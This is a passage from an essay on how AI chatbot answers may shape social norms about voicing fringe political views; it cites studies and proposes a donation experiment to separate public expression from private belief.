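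*Tailored to you* (2026) measured norms before and after people used a chatbot over time, though the norms were about chatbots. Participants became more accepting of people seeking advice, care or friendship from chatbots, and especially of people sharing intimate information with them. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no group of nonusers to compare the overall rise against. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that curt or demanding habits from chatbot conversations could carry over to conversations with people, but their hypothesis is about manners rather than political opinions.

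The Pittsburgh design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show people an assistant's answer that lists a fringe claim neutrally, one that rebuts it, or one on another subject, and then offer to pay them for authorizing a donation to a related cause, either in public or in private. If only public donations changed, that would suggest the answer had affected what people thought was acceptable to express, not what they believed.

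### Answers that reinforce the norm

Such an experiment might find that assistants make people more reluctant to voice fringe views. In the audits, mainstream chatbots usually rebutted these claims, sometimes with open disapproval. An answer that calls the replacement theory a racist conspiracy theory rejected by experts reminds the user that others may disapprove too. Sympathizers might then keep quiet without changing their minds, much as the Pittsburgh participants who heard that Clinton had won donated less in public than in private.

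If so, the many rebuttals could outweigh the occasional answer that supports a claim. But a user who thinks the assistant is politically biased may take its disapproval as the opinion of a technology company, with no bearing on what friends or neighbors would say. Expert opinion can also differ from public opinion. An assistant can accurately say that researchers widely reject the replacement theory, but a Republican user may know that many fellow Republicans agree with something similar. The people whose reactions matter most to that user may already find the view acceptable.
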